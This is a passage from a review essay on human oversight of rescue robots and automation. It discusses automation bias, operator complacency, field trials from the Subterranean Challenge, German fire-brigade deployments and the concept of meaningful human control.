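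Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, if one of the robot's tracks is slipping, the software steers harder to keep a straight course, and the video looks normal until the software can no longer keep the robot straight.

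Bainbridge wrote about people who ran the same plant every day. A rescue operator may use a robot only a few times a year, and so probably loses more skill between callouts than during them. Missions are also more eventful than a quiet night in a control room, though supervising a robot down a long, clear corridor can be just as dull.

### Losses when automation fails

Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument in 1995. Their participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends actions from stored rules. Across five conditions, they decided alone, received recommendations, approved the system's choice, could veto it, or had no part in the decision. The system then failed, leaving them to decide alone. Situation awareness and performance after the failure both got worse as automation increased, while workload did not change. People who had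 kept a role in the decision did better than those under full automation. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to the shift from working out a decision to receiving one.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments, including this one, from fields such as aviation and process control. Few reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations. A correlation of +1 means that every increase in automation raised the measure, and −1 means that every increase lowered it.

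| Effect of more automation on | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 |

All of these results except the one for workload were significant in one-tailed tests. The tests show the direction of each effect but not its size, so they can't show whether the gain is worth the loss. That also depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose a robot searches each room 30 seconds faster by itself than when someone drives it with a joystick, but after a failure its supervisor needs five minutes longer to recover than someone who had been driving all along. Automation then saves time if the robot fails less than once in ten rooms. This calculation leaves out the danger to the robot if it spends those five minutes somewhere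 unsafe, such as under a sagging ceiling.

The loss after failures looked much worse, at −0.90, in experiments where automation selected the action as well as analysing information. Onnasch and colleagues therefore advise keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern. The advice is plausible, but only two of the six experiments in this group measured performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly, doubting that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

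In studies with robots, automation has sometimes reduced operators' situation awareness and sometimes improved it. When Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robot arm, more automation improved routine performance and lowered workload but reduced situation awareness. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021), more automation went with poorer awareness in a simple task but better awareness in a complex one, where participants seemed to detect more obstacles. A likely reason is that people who struggle to steer have little attention left for their surroundings. An operator may therefore notice more if the software drives the robot across the rubble in the lobby, but less if it drives down an empty corridor.

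### Why supervisors miss failures

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and others that separated the effects of boredom from those of competition for attention. People without pilot training used a flight simulator with three tasks: tracking a target, managing fuel and monitoring the engines. When they did everything by hand, they detected over 70% of engine problems. When software monitored the engines and they had to catch its failures while doing the other two tasks, detection fell substantially. It did not fall when supervising the software was their only task.

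Researchers call overreliance on automation "complacency", but some of the reduced monitoring they describe is sensible. If one robot gets stuck every five minutes and another once an hour, an operator who watches both equally is wasting time. The mistake is to watch the second robot less than its failures justify. Operators find the right amount of monitoring hard to judge because they see few failures from a reliable robot.

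Attention can also drift when no other task competes for it. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots had more unrelated thoughts under higher automation when they did not need to interact with the system. They tended to spend the spare time on these thoughts rather than on planning the rest of the flight.

The crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, shows how long recovery can take. According to Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, the crew entered a code that the flight computer matched to the wrong radio beacon, and the plane turned off course. The crew took more than a minute to notice and then spent several minutes working out what had happened. They turned back towards the right course but kept descending, apparently without realising how close the ground was. Noticing and deciding, the two delays in the veto calculation for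 the robot in the corridor, took minutes here rather than seconds.

Drivers have similar trouble. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites a study in which 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane when automatic steering switched off without warning. In another experiment, even drivers who were watching the road drifted out of their lane. Explicit requests to take over improved drivers' reactions, but in one experiment a warning to look out for hazards was not enough. A robot that needs the joystick operator to take over should therefore request it explicitly, though this helps only with failures that its software detects.

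More recent driving research has not settled how much partial automation changes attention. In the introduction to their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some studies found workload at unsuitable levels while others found it much the same as in manual driving. They also note mixed results on how often drivers look away from the road.

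Test design may explain part of the disagreement. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) simulated a silent failure in every automated trial, in which the car's software missed a hazard and gave no alarm. Participants also heard beforehand that the system might make detection errors and cause collisions. This is a reasonable way to study how people intervene, but drivers who have been warned and who meet a failure on every trip have little chance to become complacent. Such a test therefore probably underestimates complacency with a system that has worked for months.

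### The strain of approving everything

Approving each decision keeps the operator involved, which should protect against some of these lapses. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested pilots with a computer that located and identified targets. The pilots responded faster in a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than when the system was fully automated.

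An operator who approves a computer's proposal has to understand the proposal as well as the situation, and this can take more effort than deciding alone. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators made the decisions anyway, so checking the computer only added to their work.

Kaber and Endsley found a similar loss of performance in a more detailed experiment. Thirty students eliminated coloured boxes that moved across a screen towards a deadline at its centre, under ten divisions of work between person and computer. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the task required planning. People eliminated the most boxes when they made the plan and the computer only helped to carry it out. They eliminated fewer when person and computer both generated options, which Kaber and Endsley attributed to overload. Performance did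 not differ significantly whether people chose from the computer's options or the computer chose by itself.

The last result suggests that adding an approval step may not improve decisions. But the boxes on the screen were all much alike, and the students had no information about them that the computer lacked. A human choice is most likely to help when the operator has information the robot doesn't, such as the caretaker's remark about the canteen.

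Good everyday performance under one of these divisions of work did not guarantee quick recovery from failures. In later results for the same ten levels, Endsley reports that people recovered most slowly when they could queue tasks in advance. An operator who gives the second robot a list of ten rooms and turns away may have chosen every room and still not know what the robot is doing when it gets stuck in the seventh. In the fuller report, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), both workload and situation awareness generally rose with automation, contrary to the average pattern.

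Approvals also take time, and robots can stand idle while they wait, as they did in the experiment with 24 simulated robots when operators had to plan every route. An overloaded operator can shorten the queue by answering requests without checking them, but this defeats the purpose of requiring approval.

Such routine approval is hard to detect from the answers alone. Suppose the software proposes 100 room entries, two of which are dangerous. An operator who approves everything unread is right 98 times. A perfectly careful operator approves 98 entries and refuses two, so their records differ in only two answers. Answer times are more revealing, because nobody can study a thermal image in half a second. A long answer time is weaker evidence that the operator studied the image, since they may have been talking on the radio.

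Repetition makes careful checking harder to sustain. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors disliked the repetitiveness of the work and could not tell whether their corrections had any effect. Unlike operators who approve a robot's actions beforehand, the tutors reviewed conversations afterwards, and the study recorded how the work felt, not how many errors they missed. However, the tutors had to review at least five conversations a week, while a rescue operator may have to judge five images in a few minutes.

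### Automation bias and the robot in the fire

Automation bias is the tendency to let a computer's output replace one's own checking. It leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the computer raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where they follow its wrong advice. In the office building, the operator makes an error of omission by overlooking a survivor whom the software failed to outline, and an error of commission by sending a rescue team to a radiator that the software labelled as a person. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name.

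Kaber and Endsley give an example of a fatal omission. In 1987 an airliner crashed after taking off from Detroit with its flaps and slats wrongly set, and only one person on board survived. The crew had relied on an automatic warning system, which failed to sound, and had not checked the settings themselves. *Automation*, a NASA report on decision aids, notes that organisations introduced such aids explicitly to reduce human error.

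Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a staged fire that Robinette and colleagues used to study overtrust in robots. A machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a meeting room, supposedly to fill in a survey and read an article. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, it performed badly on the way, for example by entering the wrong room and circling there. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had used to come in.

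All 26 volunteers followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it fail. Even with only 13 people in that group, the true rate of following among people who have just seen the robot fail is unlikely to be below about 79%. Smaller follow-up tests brought the total to 42 volunteers. An experimenter told some of them that the robot had broken down, but they followed it anyway. People began to question its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some went towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

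Going to the back exit may have been a reasonable guess, because the corridor was full of smoke and the robot might have known of a safer route. The main experiment therefore can't fully separate such guesses from overtrust. The blocked room is better evidence of overtrust, but few people faced it. The volunteers were evacuees, mostly students, who had never operated the robot, and a trained operator with a map might have been harder to mislead.

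In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suggest that in this experiment the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. If so, calm laboratory tests may underestimate how readily an operator at a real explosion will accept a robot's advice.

### Practice and adaptive automation

Bainbridge's remedy for fading skill was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, to train them on a simulator. This follows from the argument, but Bainbridge suggested it without a trial. Practising by hand also has drawbacks during a rescue. In the maze experiment described earlier, people driving by joystick had about four times as many collisions as the automatic driver, and an operator practising with one robot can't attend to three others.

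Practice between callouts is safer and fits the way rescue teams work. It should include sudden handovers in difficult places, since driving down a clear corridor doesn't teach operators how to free a trapped track. Simulators can't include faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of specific responses. The most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

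Adaptive automation is meant to restore the operator's involvement when attention drops. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* applies this to air traffic control, using brain signals to decide when to change the level of automation. Eye movements are another possible trigger. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* uses them to tell whether a person has disengaged from a supervisory task or become less vigilant. An operator who has turned to another task may only need a reminder, while one who is worn out may need to be replaced.

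Even if a system could perfectly detect that the operator isn't following the robot, giving them more control in response would be dangerous beside a hole in the floor. The robot should first stop somewhere safe or ask the operator a simple question about its surroundings. Increasing automation can also cause problems. Endsley cites experiments in which switching automation on during a busy period increased workload, because operators also had to start and check it.

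Operators also need help catching up after an interruption. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an interface by Scott and colleagues that does this for people supervising several drones. One version replayed recent events, and the other showed them as bookmarks on a timeline. A ten-second replay would use up a third of a level 6 robot's thirty-second warning, so bookmarks may be better when a robot is about to act.

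### Explanations and uncertainty

Gouraud and colleagues quote power plant operators who avoided higher levels of automation because they "don't know what it is doing". An explanation might help such operators rely on the software when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. But Faas and colleagues describe mixed results from explainable AI research that aimed to help people and AI perform better together.

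One reason is the time it takes to read. If each of 40 images comes with an explanation that takes ten seconds to read, the operator spends almost seven minutes reading explanations. Bainbridge also pointed out that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and a speed they can follow, even if other methods would work better.

An explanation can also steer the operator's answer. A caption such as "warm, body-sized, partly covered" draws attention to the features that suggest a person and away from the pipe that leads into the shape. The operator may then agree with the software without judging the image independently. One safeguard is to show the raw image first and reveal the software's label only after recording the operator's answer. This preserves a second opinion but takes extra time on every image, so it seems most worthwhile where a mistake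 could be fatal.

A display of uncertainty is quicker to read. In a small test by Ruan and colleagues, operators who saw scores for sensor noise and other conditions changed the robot's autonomy sooner, but they did not find significantly more victims. Such scores help only if they match the software's real accuracy, and Pathak and Krishna found that the stated confidence of the models they tested did not match the models' accuracy.

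Even accurate confidence scores can draw an operator's attention away from high-confidence mistakes. Suppose software labels 100 images as showing no person, 90 with high confidence and ten with low confidence. If 2% of the high-confidence labels and 40% of the low-confidence labels are wrong, then on average 1.8 of the high-confidence images and four of the low-confidence images do show someone. Checking only the ten low-confidence images is efficient, since it can correct four mistakes. But it leaves almost a third of the missed people unfound, because their images were scored as the safest to ignore.

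### Test cases for approvers

A supervisor can measure an approver's attention by inserting cases with known answers, such as an old thermal image of a person. These cases may also help maintain the approver's attention. Gouraud and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Manly and colleagues in which people detected a larger share of signals when signals were more common.

Bainbridge warned that a cruder version of this remedy, making the computer fail more often on purpose, would keep operators busy but make them stop trusting it. Test images avoid some of this harm if the operator knows they exist and learns straight after answering that an image was a test. The images must closely resemble real cases, or the operator will learn to recognise the tests instead of watching for survivors.

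Passing a few tests is also weak evidence. An operator who catches all ten could still miss up to 26% of such cases, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the miss rate is below 10% takes 29 tests without a miss. At 15 seconds each, those tests would take more than seven minutes, which a team can spare in training but hardly while people are under the rubble.

Feedback on real decisions takes less of the operator's time and addresses a complaint of the tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues. The study tested six changes to the tutors' interface. A filter for choosing which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and a sharing feature gave the tutors a sense of community, but they still doubted whether their corrections mattered because they couldn't see what happened afterwards. A rescue team could give its operator this feedback by radioing back what it found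 at each location the operator reported. The team would learn less about the shapes the operator dismissed as radiators, unless someone later checked those too.

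## Evidence from search-and-rescue trials and deployments

Most of the experiments on monitoring and approval took place in laboratories and simulators. Few researchers have used real robots to test whether a search goes better when an operator directs it. Robinson and colleagues did so with the Australian team from the Subterranean Challenge, in 16 missions totaling ten hours. Four missions took place in natural caves, and the other twelve, at a test site in Brisbane, compared robots that an operator could direct with robots that explored by themselves.

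### Twelve runs with and without direction

Each of the twelve runs lasted 30 minutes. On each of three days, the researchers used fencing, barriers and barrels to build a new course with tunnels, narrow gaps and dead ends. They hid 16 objects in it, including ropes, helmets, backpacks and a mannequin representing a survivor. A find scored a point if the report gave the right kind of object and a location within five metres of its true position. Most runs used three ground robots, two tracked and one four-legged, but one pair of runs used four robots.

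Two expert operators took part, each with about 100 hours of experience with the system. Each did one session a day, a directed run followed by an autonomous run on the same course. In the directed run, the operator could drive a robot by joystick, place waypoints, assign tasks or mark regions for the robots to search first. In the autonomous run, the operator sent the robots to a common starting point, launched them, and then could not intervene, even if a robot was stuck or heading for ground it couldn't cross.

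| Six runs in each condition | Directed | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered (m²) | 17,714 | 15,937 |
| Distance driven by all robots (m) | 9,455 | 8,324 |
| Average time to the first detection (min:s) | 2:24 | 3:02 |
| Average wait from detection to the operator's review | 1:43 | 1:08 |
| Average wait from review to scoring | 1:41 | 0:31 |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |

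The directed teams found 11% more objects and covered 11% more ground. Their operators helped most at obstacles. On one course, an extra obstacle left only a narrow gap. The autonomous team got stuck there, but the directed team got past with its operator's help. One operator said that at such a gap the robot needed only a short push with the joystick, or perhaps a couple of waypoints.

On easier ground, directing the robots made little difference. In the last pair of runs, both teams found all 16 objects, and the autonomous team finished four minutes sooner.

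### The people in the autonomous runs

A person confirmed every report in both conditions. The detectors raised too many false alarms for a team to submit everything its robots detected, as they did in the Subterranean Challenge, on which the researchers modelled the trial. The Challenge also capped the number of reports, allowing 40 for 20 objects in the earlier rounds and setting a tighter limit in the final.

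The operator of an "autonomous" team was therefore in the loop for reports under the causal definitions, but had no control over exploration. Safety staff followed each robot on foot and could stop it in an emergency, so they were on the loop for falls and collisions. The researchers also placed the radio relays beforehand, because only an operator can start a relay drop. The trial therefore measured what an operator adds by directing robots, but it doesn't show that the robots could have searched without people.

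The rules for confirming reports differed between the two conditions. In a directed run, the operator could correct a report's label or position, but in an autonomous run they could only accept or reject the report, even if the picture made a mistake obvious. The autonomous teams probably lost some points as a result. In the first directed run, for example, the operator clicked around on the map to work out where at least one object was, and thought that nobody could have scored that point without an operator. Some of the nine-object gap may therefore come from correcting reports rather than from directing robots.

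### Six pairs of runs

Two of the six pairs tied, at 15 objects each and 16 each, so the entire gap came from the other four. If direction made no difference, all four would favour the same side by chance one time in eight. The operator of one autonomous run classified two objects after time ran out, and the gap would have been seven if those had counted.

The paper's account of the missed objects doesn't match its scores. It lists four cases in which both teams missed the same object, three in which only the autonomous team missed one and one in which only the directed team missed one. That would make five misses for the directed teams and seven for the autonomous teams, but the scores imply six and 15.

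Another problem is that the directed run always came first and the objects stayed in the same places all day. By the autonomous run, the operator had already seen most of them, and a helmet in a dim picture is easier to confirm for someone who knows it is there. This favoured the autonomous teams, while the ban on corrections worked against them, and the two effects cannot be separated in the results.

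Neither affects the ground covered, so coverage is the cleaner measure. But several pairs ended with about the same coverage, so much of the difference seems to come from the course with the narrow gap. There is good evidence that an expert operator can keep a search going when the robots can't get past an obstacle on their own, but much weaker evidence for a general advantage of 11%.

The safety figures support no conclusion because the five events were split as evenly as possible, with two in the directed runs and three in the autonomous runs. In the directed runs, one robot fell into a ditch, and safety staff stopped another on a steep ramp before it could fall. In the autonomous runs, one robot caught on equipment, one fell over and one pulled at temporary fencing. Robinson and colleagues also report one stop per 563 minutes of robot time in the directed runs and one per 371 in the autonomous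 runs, a reduction of 34%. These intervals appear to be about twice as long as they should be, because the robots in each condition ran for at most 570 minutes in total, which gives at most 285 and 190 minutes per event.

### Slower reviews and busier operators

On average, a detection took 3 minutes 24 seconds to pass from the robot through the operator's review to scoring in the directed runs, and 1 minute 39 seconds in the autonomous runs. If the object were a survivor in the canteen of the damaged office building, the rescue team would hear about them 1 minute 45 seconds later in a directed run because the operator was busy directing robots.

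Divided attention is probably not the only cause. In the autonomous runs, the operators had seen the objects before and had no corrections to make, and both factors would have shortened their reviews. Nobody had asked them to keep the delay short. The delay can still matter in a contest. In the Subterranean Challenge final, the Australian team tied for the highest score but came second on the tie-break, which depended on the time of the last detection.

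Robinson and colleagues suggest giving operators fewer robots, or relieving them of directing robots so that they can respond quickly. A team could also add a second person who only reviews pictures. Field crews have long used a similar arrangement, with one person operating the controls and another watching the screen.

Both operators rated effort and mental, physical and time demands higher for directed runs than for autonomous runs, but rated their own performance about the same. One found watching the robots less stressful than directing them, but more frustrating. The ratings probably understate the workload of a real mission. The same operator said they hardly concentrated on the robots' safety because they knew other people were watching the robots. In a real mission, nobody could follow a robot on foot under a sagging ceiling to watch it.

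### What the operators did with their control

The paper gives two figures for the operators' joystick use. The first is an average of 2 minutes 3 seconds per directed run, reported as 7.6% of mission time. This appears to measure the operator's time, although 2 minutes 3 seconds is closer to 7% of half an hour. The second, 1.25%, comes from a breakdown of the robots' time by mode, with 70% in directed autonomy and 12% in full autonomy. The rest was presumably emergency stop, which each robot stayed in until its first use.

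While an operator steers one robot for two minutes, the other two or three are in another mode, so 2 minutes 3 seconds would be about 2.2% of all the robots' time. Counting robot time instead of operator time therefore explains most, but not all, of the difference between the two figures. The paper doesn't state what the 1.25% is a share of. By either measure, the operators rarely drove the robots and mostly set priorities.

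Operators used the joystick mainly to get robots through tight places and to save time near the end of a run. While using it, even for a few seconds, an operator could do nothing else. One described having to choose between steering one robot through a door and another up a hill. Reasons for intervening could also have little to do with whether the robots needed help. After equipment trouble, an operator reported being in a worse mood than the day before and wanting to intervene more often.

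Watching the autonomous runs made both operators more willing to let the robots work without intervening. One had expected the robots to run out of time on the routes they chose, and was surprised when they covered the area quickly. The same operator recalled an earlier cave run in which the operators lost confidence in the robots and took manual control, which made the robots roll over and damaged them.

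The operators could have prevented some of the failures they saw. The exploration software sends robots to frontiers, the boundaries between mapped and unmapped space. In a tunnel, these are small and mostly lead somewhere useful. Outdoors, the software found huge frontiers in open ground, and in one run the robots kept exploring those while part of the tunnel remained unsearched. An operator could have seen the missing section on the map and sent a robot there.

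Some failures were also hard for the operator to see. When a motor failed, the interface gave no clear warning, and the operator found out only after returning to that robot and seeing it had not moved. An operator who has just learned to trust the robots will probably check on them less often, so this kind of failure may last longer. Robinson and colleagues saw no sign of complacency, but half-hour runs by two people who knew they were in an experiment are a poor test for it.

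The results may not apply to less experienced operators. Jiang and colleagues used the same robot software in their tunnel simulator, where novices' interventions brought no significant gain. Novices may still be useful if they let the robot drive. *I call shotgun!*, an older study, tested more than 100 novices on a real search task with a single robot. It reports the best performance when the robot drove and the operator concentrated on the search, giving only intermittent direction. The experts in Brisbane chose to work in a similar way.

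### Caves and contests

The four cave runs took place before the controlled trial, in natural caves at Chillagoe in Queensland. The Australian team staged them itself after the contest's cave round was cancelled because of the pandemic. Each run lasted an hour, and across all four the team correctly reported 16 of 44 objects. The ground robots detected 14 of these, and the operator found the other two by inspecting the map.

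The operators drove by joystick for 8.65 minutes in total, or 3.6% of the four hours, mostly to send robots into new areas. All four runs scored four points, including the one in which the robots were active for the shortest time and travelled the least. Robinson and colleagues took the small amount of intervention as a sign that full autonomy might be possible, and designed the twelve later runs to test this. The cave runs alone can't show that full autonomy is possible, because all of them had an operator.

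These results show how much the surroundings matter. The team found 36% of the objects in the caves with an operator, and 84% at the Brisbane site without one. The runs also differed in length and layout, but the gap is far larger than any difference that an operator's direction made on the test courses. A fire service should therefore be cautious about applying a success rate from a test site to a collapsed building.

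According to Robinson and colleagues, directed autonomy was also the most effective way to run the team in the Subterranean Challenge. The Robotics Challenge supports autonomy less strongly, because its more autonomous robots didn't always rank higher. Differences in the tasks may explain part of this contrast. In *Lessons from robot-assisted disaster response deployments*, Surmann, Daun and colleagues describe the Robotics Challenge as a test of teleoperated robots that emphasized handling tools made for people. A robot can usually recover from a wrong turn in a tunnel, but it may fail a task by dropping a power tool.

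Both contests share a limitation. Surmann and colleagues point out that in all the rescue competitions they reviewed, the developers operated the robots. None of the competitions placed a robot team within a realistic chain of command, where the operator takes orders from an incident commander who may never have worked with robots.

### What police searchers need

*Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (Zhou, Twardy and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups with eight police officers from five agencies in Virginia, all of whom had searched for missing people. These officers mostly look for children, older people with dementia and people with mental health conditions, in streets and gardens rather than rubble.

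The officers said that a commander starts from the missing person's last known position and habits, divides the map into zones, and constantly revises the plan as teams report clues or empty streets. There are rarely enough searchers to cover every promising place at once. One officer said that "even small reductions in workload matter". Officers also distrusted witnesses' descriptions of clothing, because people confuse green with blue and purple with red.

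Zhou and colleagues conclude from this that robots would be most useful for repetitive work, such as patrolling pavements and the edges of water or searching a zone again. One officer estimated that searchers find about half of missing older adults on or near a pavement. The researchers recommend robots that follow an assigned route under light supervision, since a robot that someone must drive would occupy the staff it was meant to free. Detections should reach officers as leads they can accept or dismiss. Each change of plan should leave a record of the evidence behind it, who approved it and when.

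The officer would be on the loop for driving and in the loop for identifying the missing person and changing the plan. A record of approvals would help anyone who later had to defend the search, but it should also include each robot's default action, as any mission log should.

The study is better evidence about the officers' work than about robots. None of the agencies had such a fleet, so the officers were discussing hypothetical machines. The researchers introduced the idea with slides about affordable robots on campus patrol, which may have steered the discussion. They also derived the design requirements themselves. They cite a New York police trial of K5, a 400-pound robot, in the Times Square subway station, where it met with public scepticism and had limited practical use.

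### Three deployments in Germany

Surmann and colleagues report on three real missions by the task force of the German Rescue Robotics Center, which brings together firefighters and researchers. Researchers operated the robots because the fire brigade had not yet trained on the experimental ones.

In February 2021, a fire wrecked a metalworking factory in Berlin and left toxic substances behind. The authorities banned people from entering, and contaminated water on the floor ruled out ground robots. The team flew a drone in through an opening in the roof. Its camera could not look up, so the pilot could not see the way out. A second drone hovered above the opening, and its pilot used that view to guide the first one in and out. Inside the building, the first drone took panoramic pictures by itself. Heat had bent some of the roof hatches too far for a drone to pass, so the team lowered a camera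 through them on a 1.5-metre rope hung from a drone.

That July, floods undercut houses in the town of Erftstadt. Drones photographed the area on successive days, and software turned the pictures into 3D models. Comparing the models showed that the water had fallen by about 40 centimetres. Without the water's pressure against the bank, more ground could collapse, so commanders pulled their crews back by 100 metres. This may be the clearest benefit in the three missions, and it came from automatic image analysis, which did not require a robot that chose its own actions.

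The ground robot and a larger drone were not used at Erftstadt, where the responders had no experience with them and the commander had to judge whether a robot would help or only get in the way. The researchers had to suggest many of the drone flights. More autonomy would not have solved this problem, since nobody had decided to send the robot in.

The third mission followed a fire in a large apartment building in Essen in February 2022. A tracked robot inspected four flats near the presumed origin of the fire. The robot had software for driving to waypoints by itself, but the team did not use it because they doubted that the software could control the robot on loose debris. The operator drove by hand, using a live 3D map that showed how close the robot was to the walls. The map needed Wi-Fi, which was good enough only about 70% of the time. During the gaps, the operator could still control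 the robot over a separate radio link, but driving was harder without the map.

The ground robot took 165 minutes to cover the four flats. The day before, a pilot had flown a small drone with a panoramic camera through five other flats in four and a half minutes. The jobs were different, because the ground robot also scanned the rooms for a detailed model. But when a team needs a first look at a building, choosing a more suitable machine may save more time than increasing autonomy.

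All three accounts come from people who took part in the missions, and none of the missions had a comparison without robots. But the participants describe their failures in useful detail, and these failures have little to do with the switching and allocation methods that researchers test most. The robots lacked a reliable link, the team didn't trust the automatic driving on that terrain, or the commander didn't know what to ask for.

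Robinson and colleagues, citing Murphy, report that human operators contribute to more than half of robot failures. But people have driven most disaster robots by hand, so a large share of failures would involve an operator even if the operators were very good. The figure therefore doesn't show that autonomous robots would fail less often.

### New York and the Strait of Hormuz

Firehouse's *Fire Departments Considering a Robotics Program Benefit from Lessons Learned by FDNY* (2026) describes the New York fire department's 14-year process of building a robotics programme, which covers both drones and ground robots. The department is the largest in the United States. The length of the process suggests commitment but is not evidence of autonomy, because a department can operate both kinds of robot entirely by hand for years.

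AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push* reports that an uncrewed Navy vessel rescued two US Army aviators from the sea in June 2026, after Iran had apparently shot them down near the Strait of Hormuz. The vessel, a 24-foot Corsair, took them to another location, where a helicopter lifted them out. The operation took two hours. Military officials called it their first rescue by a drone at sea.

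The vessel is sold largely on its autonomy, and its manufacturer says it can wait at sea by itself for more than 50 days. For the rescue, which is its best-known, an operator piloted it remotely. That was probably the right choice. The Navy uses these vessels for surveillance, and one analyst told AFP that they aren't necessarily equipped for search and rescue. Software trained or tested for patrols may have no safe way to approach a person in the water, whom the hull or propeller could kill. Waiting unattended for a long time and then being piloted remotely is a simple form of variable autonomy, in which the operator takes over once, at the point where a mistake becomes irreversible.

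## Moral decisions, responsibility and the law

The operator who piloted the Navy vessel would presumably have had to answer for an accident. When software makes some of the decisions, the person who has to answer for an accident may not have controlled what caused it. Suppose the third robot enters the room with the sagging ceiling, knocks a prop loose and kills a survivor. The operator may have missed the warning, the engineers may never have considered such a ceiling, and the incident commander may have known little about the robots. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a system causes harm but nobody had the knowledge and control needed to be responsible for it.

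The requirement of meaningful human control is meant to prevent such gaps. It comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners demanded that people, not computers, remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. The principle won wide support before anyone had worked out in detail what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing, that any autonomous system must meet.

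### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, which requires it to detect the relevant facts reliably. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that correctly distinguished photographs of wolves and huskies, but only by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

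A survivor detector could fail in the same way. Suppose its designers trained it on people who were warmer than the walls behind them. In a burning building, the walls may be hotter than a person, who then appears as a cool shape that the software ignores. The detector was tracking warmth rather than people, and exercises in a cold training hall would not have revealed this.

The system must also adapt when people's reasons change. Suppose a firefighting robot is cooling a server room when a neighbour reports a child on the floor above. The commander now has a much stronger reason to send the robot upstairs. If the robot keeps cooling the server room because nobody can redirect it, it fails the tracking condition, even though it is following its last order.

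The reasons can come from someone other than the operator. A robot can refuse an order to drive over a fire hose because the fire service forbade it in advance, and still be under meaningful human control. Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee that a decision is right, because a robot that carries out a reckless commander's plan can satisfy both conditions.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

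For example, an engineer may know that steam blinds a robot's laser scanner, but assume that the fire service is responsible for deciding where to use the robot. The operator may accept that responsibility, but believe that the scanner works in steam because all the training took place in a dry hall. If the robot then hits a firefighter in a steam-filled corridor, nobody meets the tracing condition. The operator would have met it if the training had covered the effect of steam on the scanner.

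A person can also be responsible for a failure because of an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink and drive. If a commander knowingly puts an exhausted operator in charge of four robots, the commander may be responsible for a warning the operator misses. Operators have a duty to check beforehand that the equipment will let them do their job, for instance by testing the stop button outside the building, and designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

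Neither condition requires someone to be at the controls. In the weapons debate, some writers insist that a person must decide shortly before each attack, while another argues that proper planning is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can be distant in time and place, but doubt that existing military procedures give commanders the understanding they need. A commander who understands the robots and puts a dangerous room off limits may therefore have meaningful control without watching the room. An operator in the loop lacks such control if they are "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from Horowitz and Scharre.

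Critics have raised problems with both conditions. Verhagen and colleagues describe an argument that only tracing determines who is responsible, and that tracking cannot help to identify them. On this view, a trapped person is a reason for anyone to attempt a rescue, so a robot's response to that reason doesn't single out one human.

In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) points out that the relevant reasons don't always favour one action. Suppose a robot has found two survivors and has enough charge to bring an air supply to only one of them. The reasons for helping each may be equally strong, or impossible to compare. The software will still choose, perhaps by going to whichever survivor it detected first, but it won't be following the balance of reasons. A human operator may have no better grounds for choosing, but they can make the choice knowingly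 and answer for it.

### Handing over the morally sensitive decisions

In the firefighting scheme of Verhagen and colleagues, the robot leaves morally sensitive decisions to the operator to preserve meaningful human control. They call a situation morally sensitive if what someone does in it can affect another person's welfare, rights or values. Driving around a desk would not normally count, but choosing between the safety of firefighters and the rescue of a victim would.

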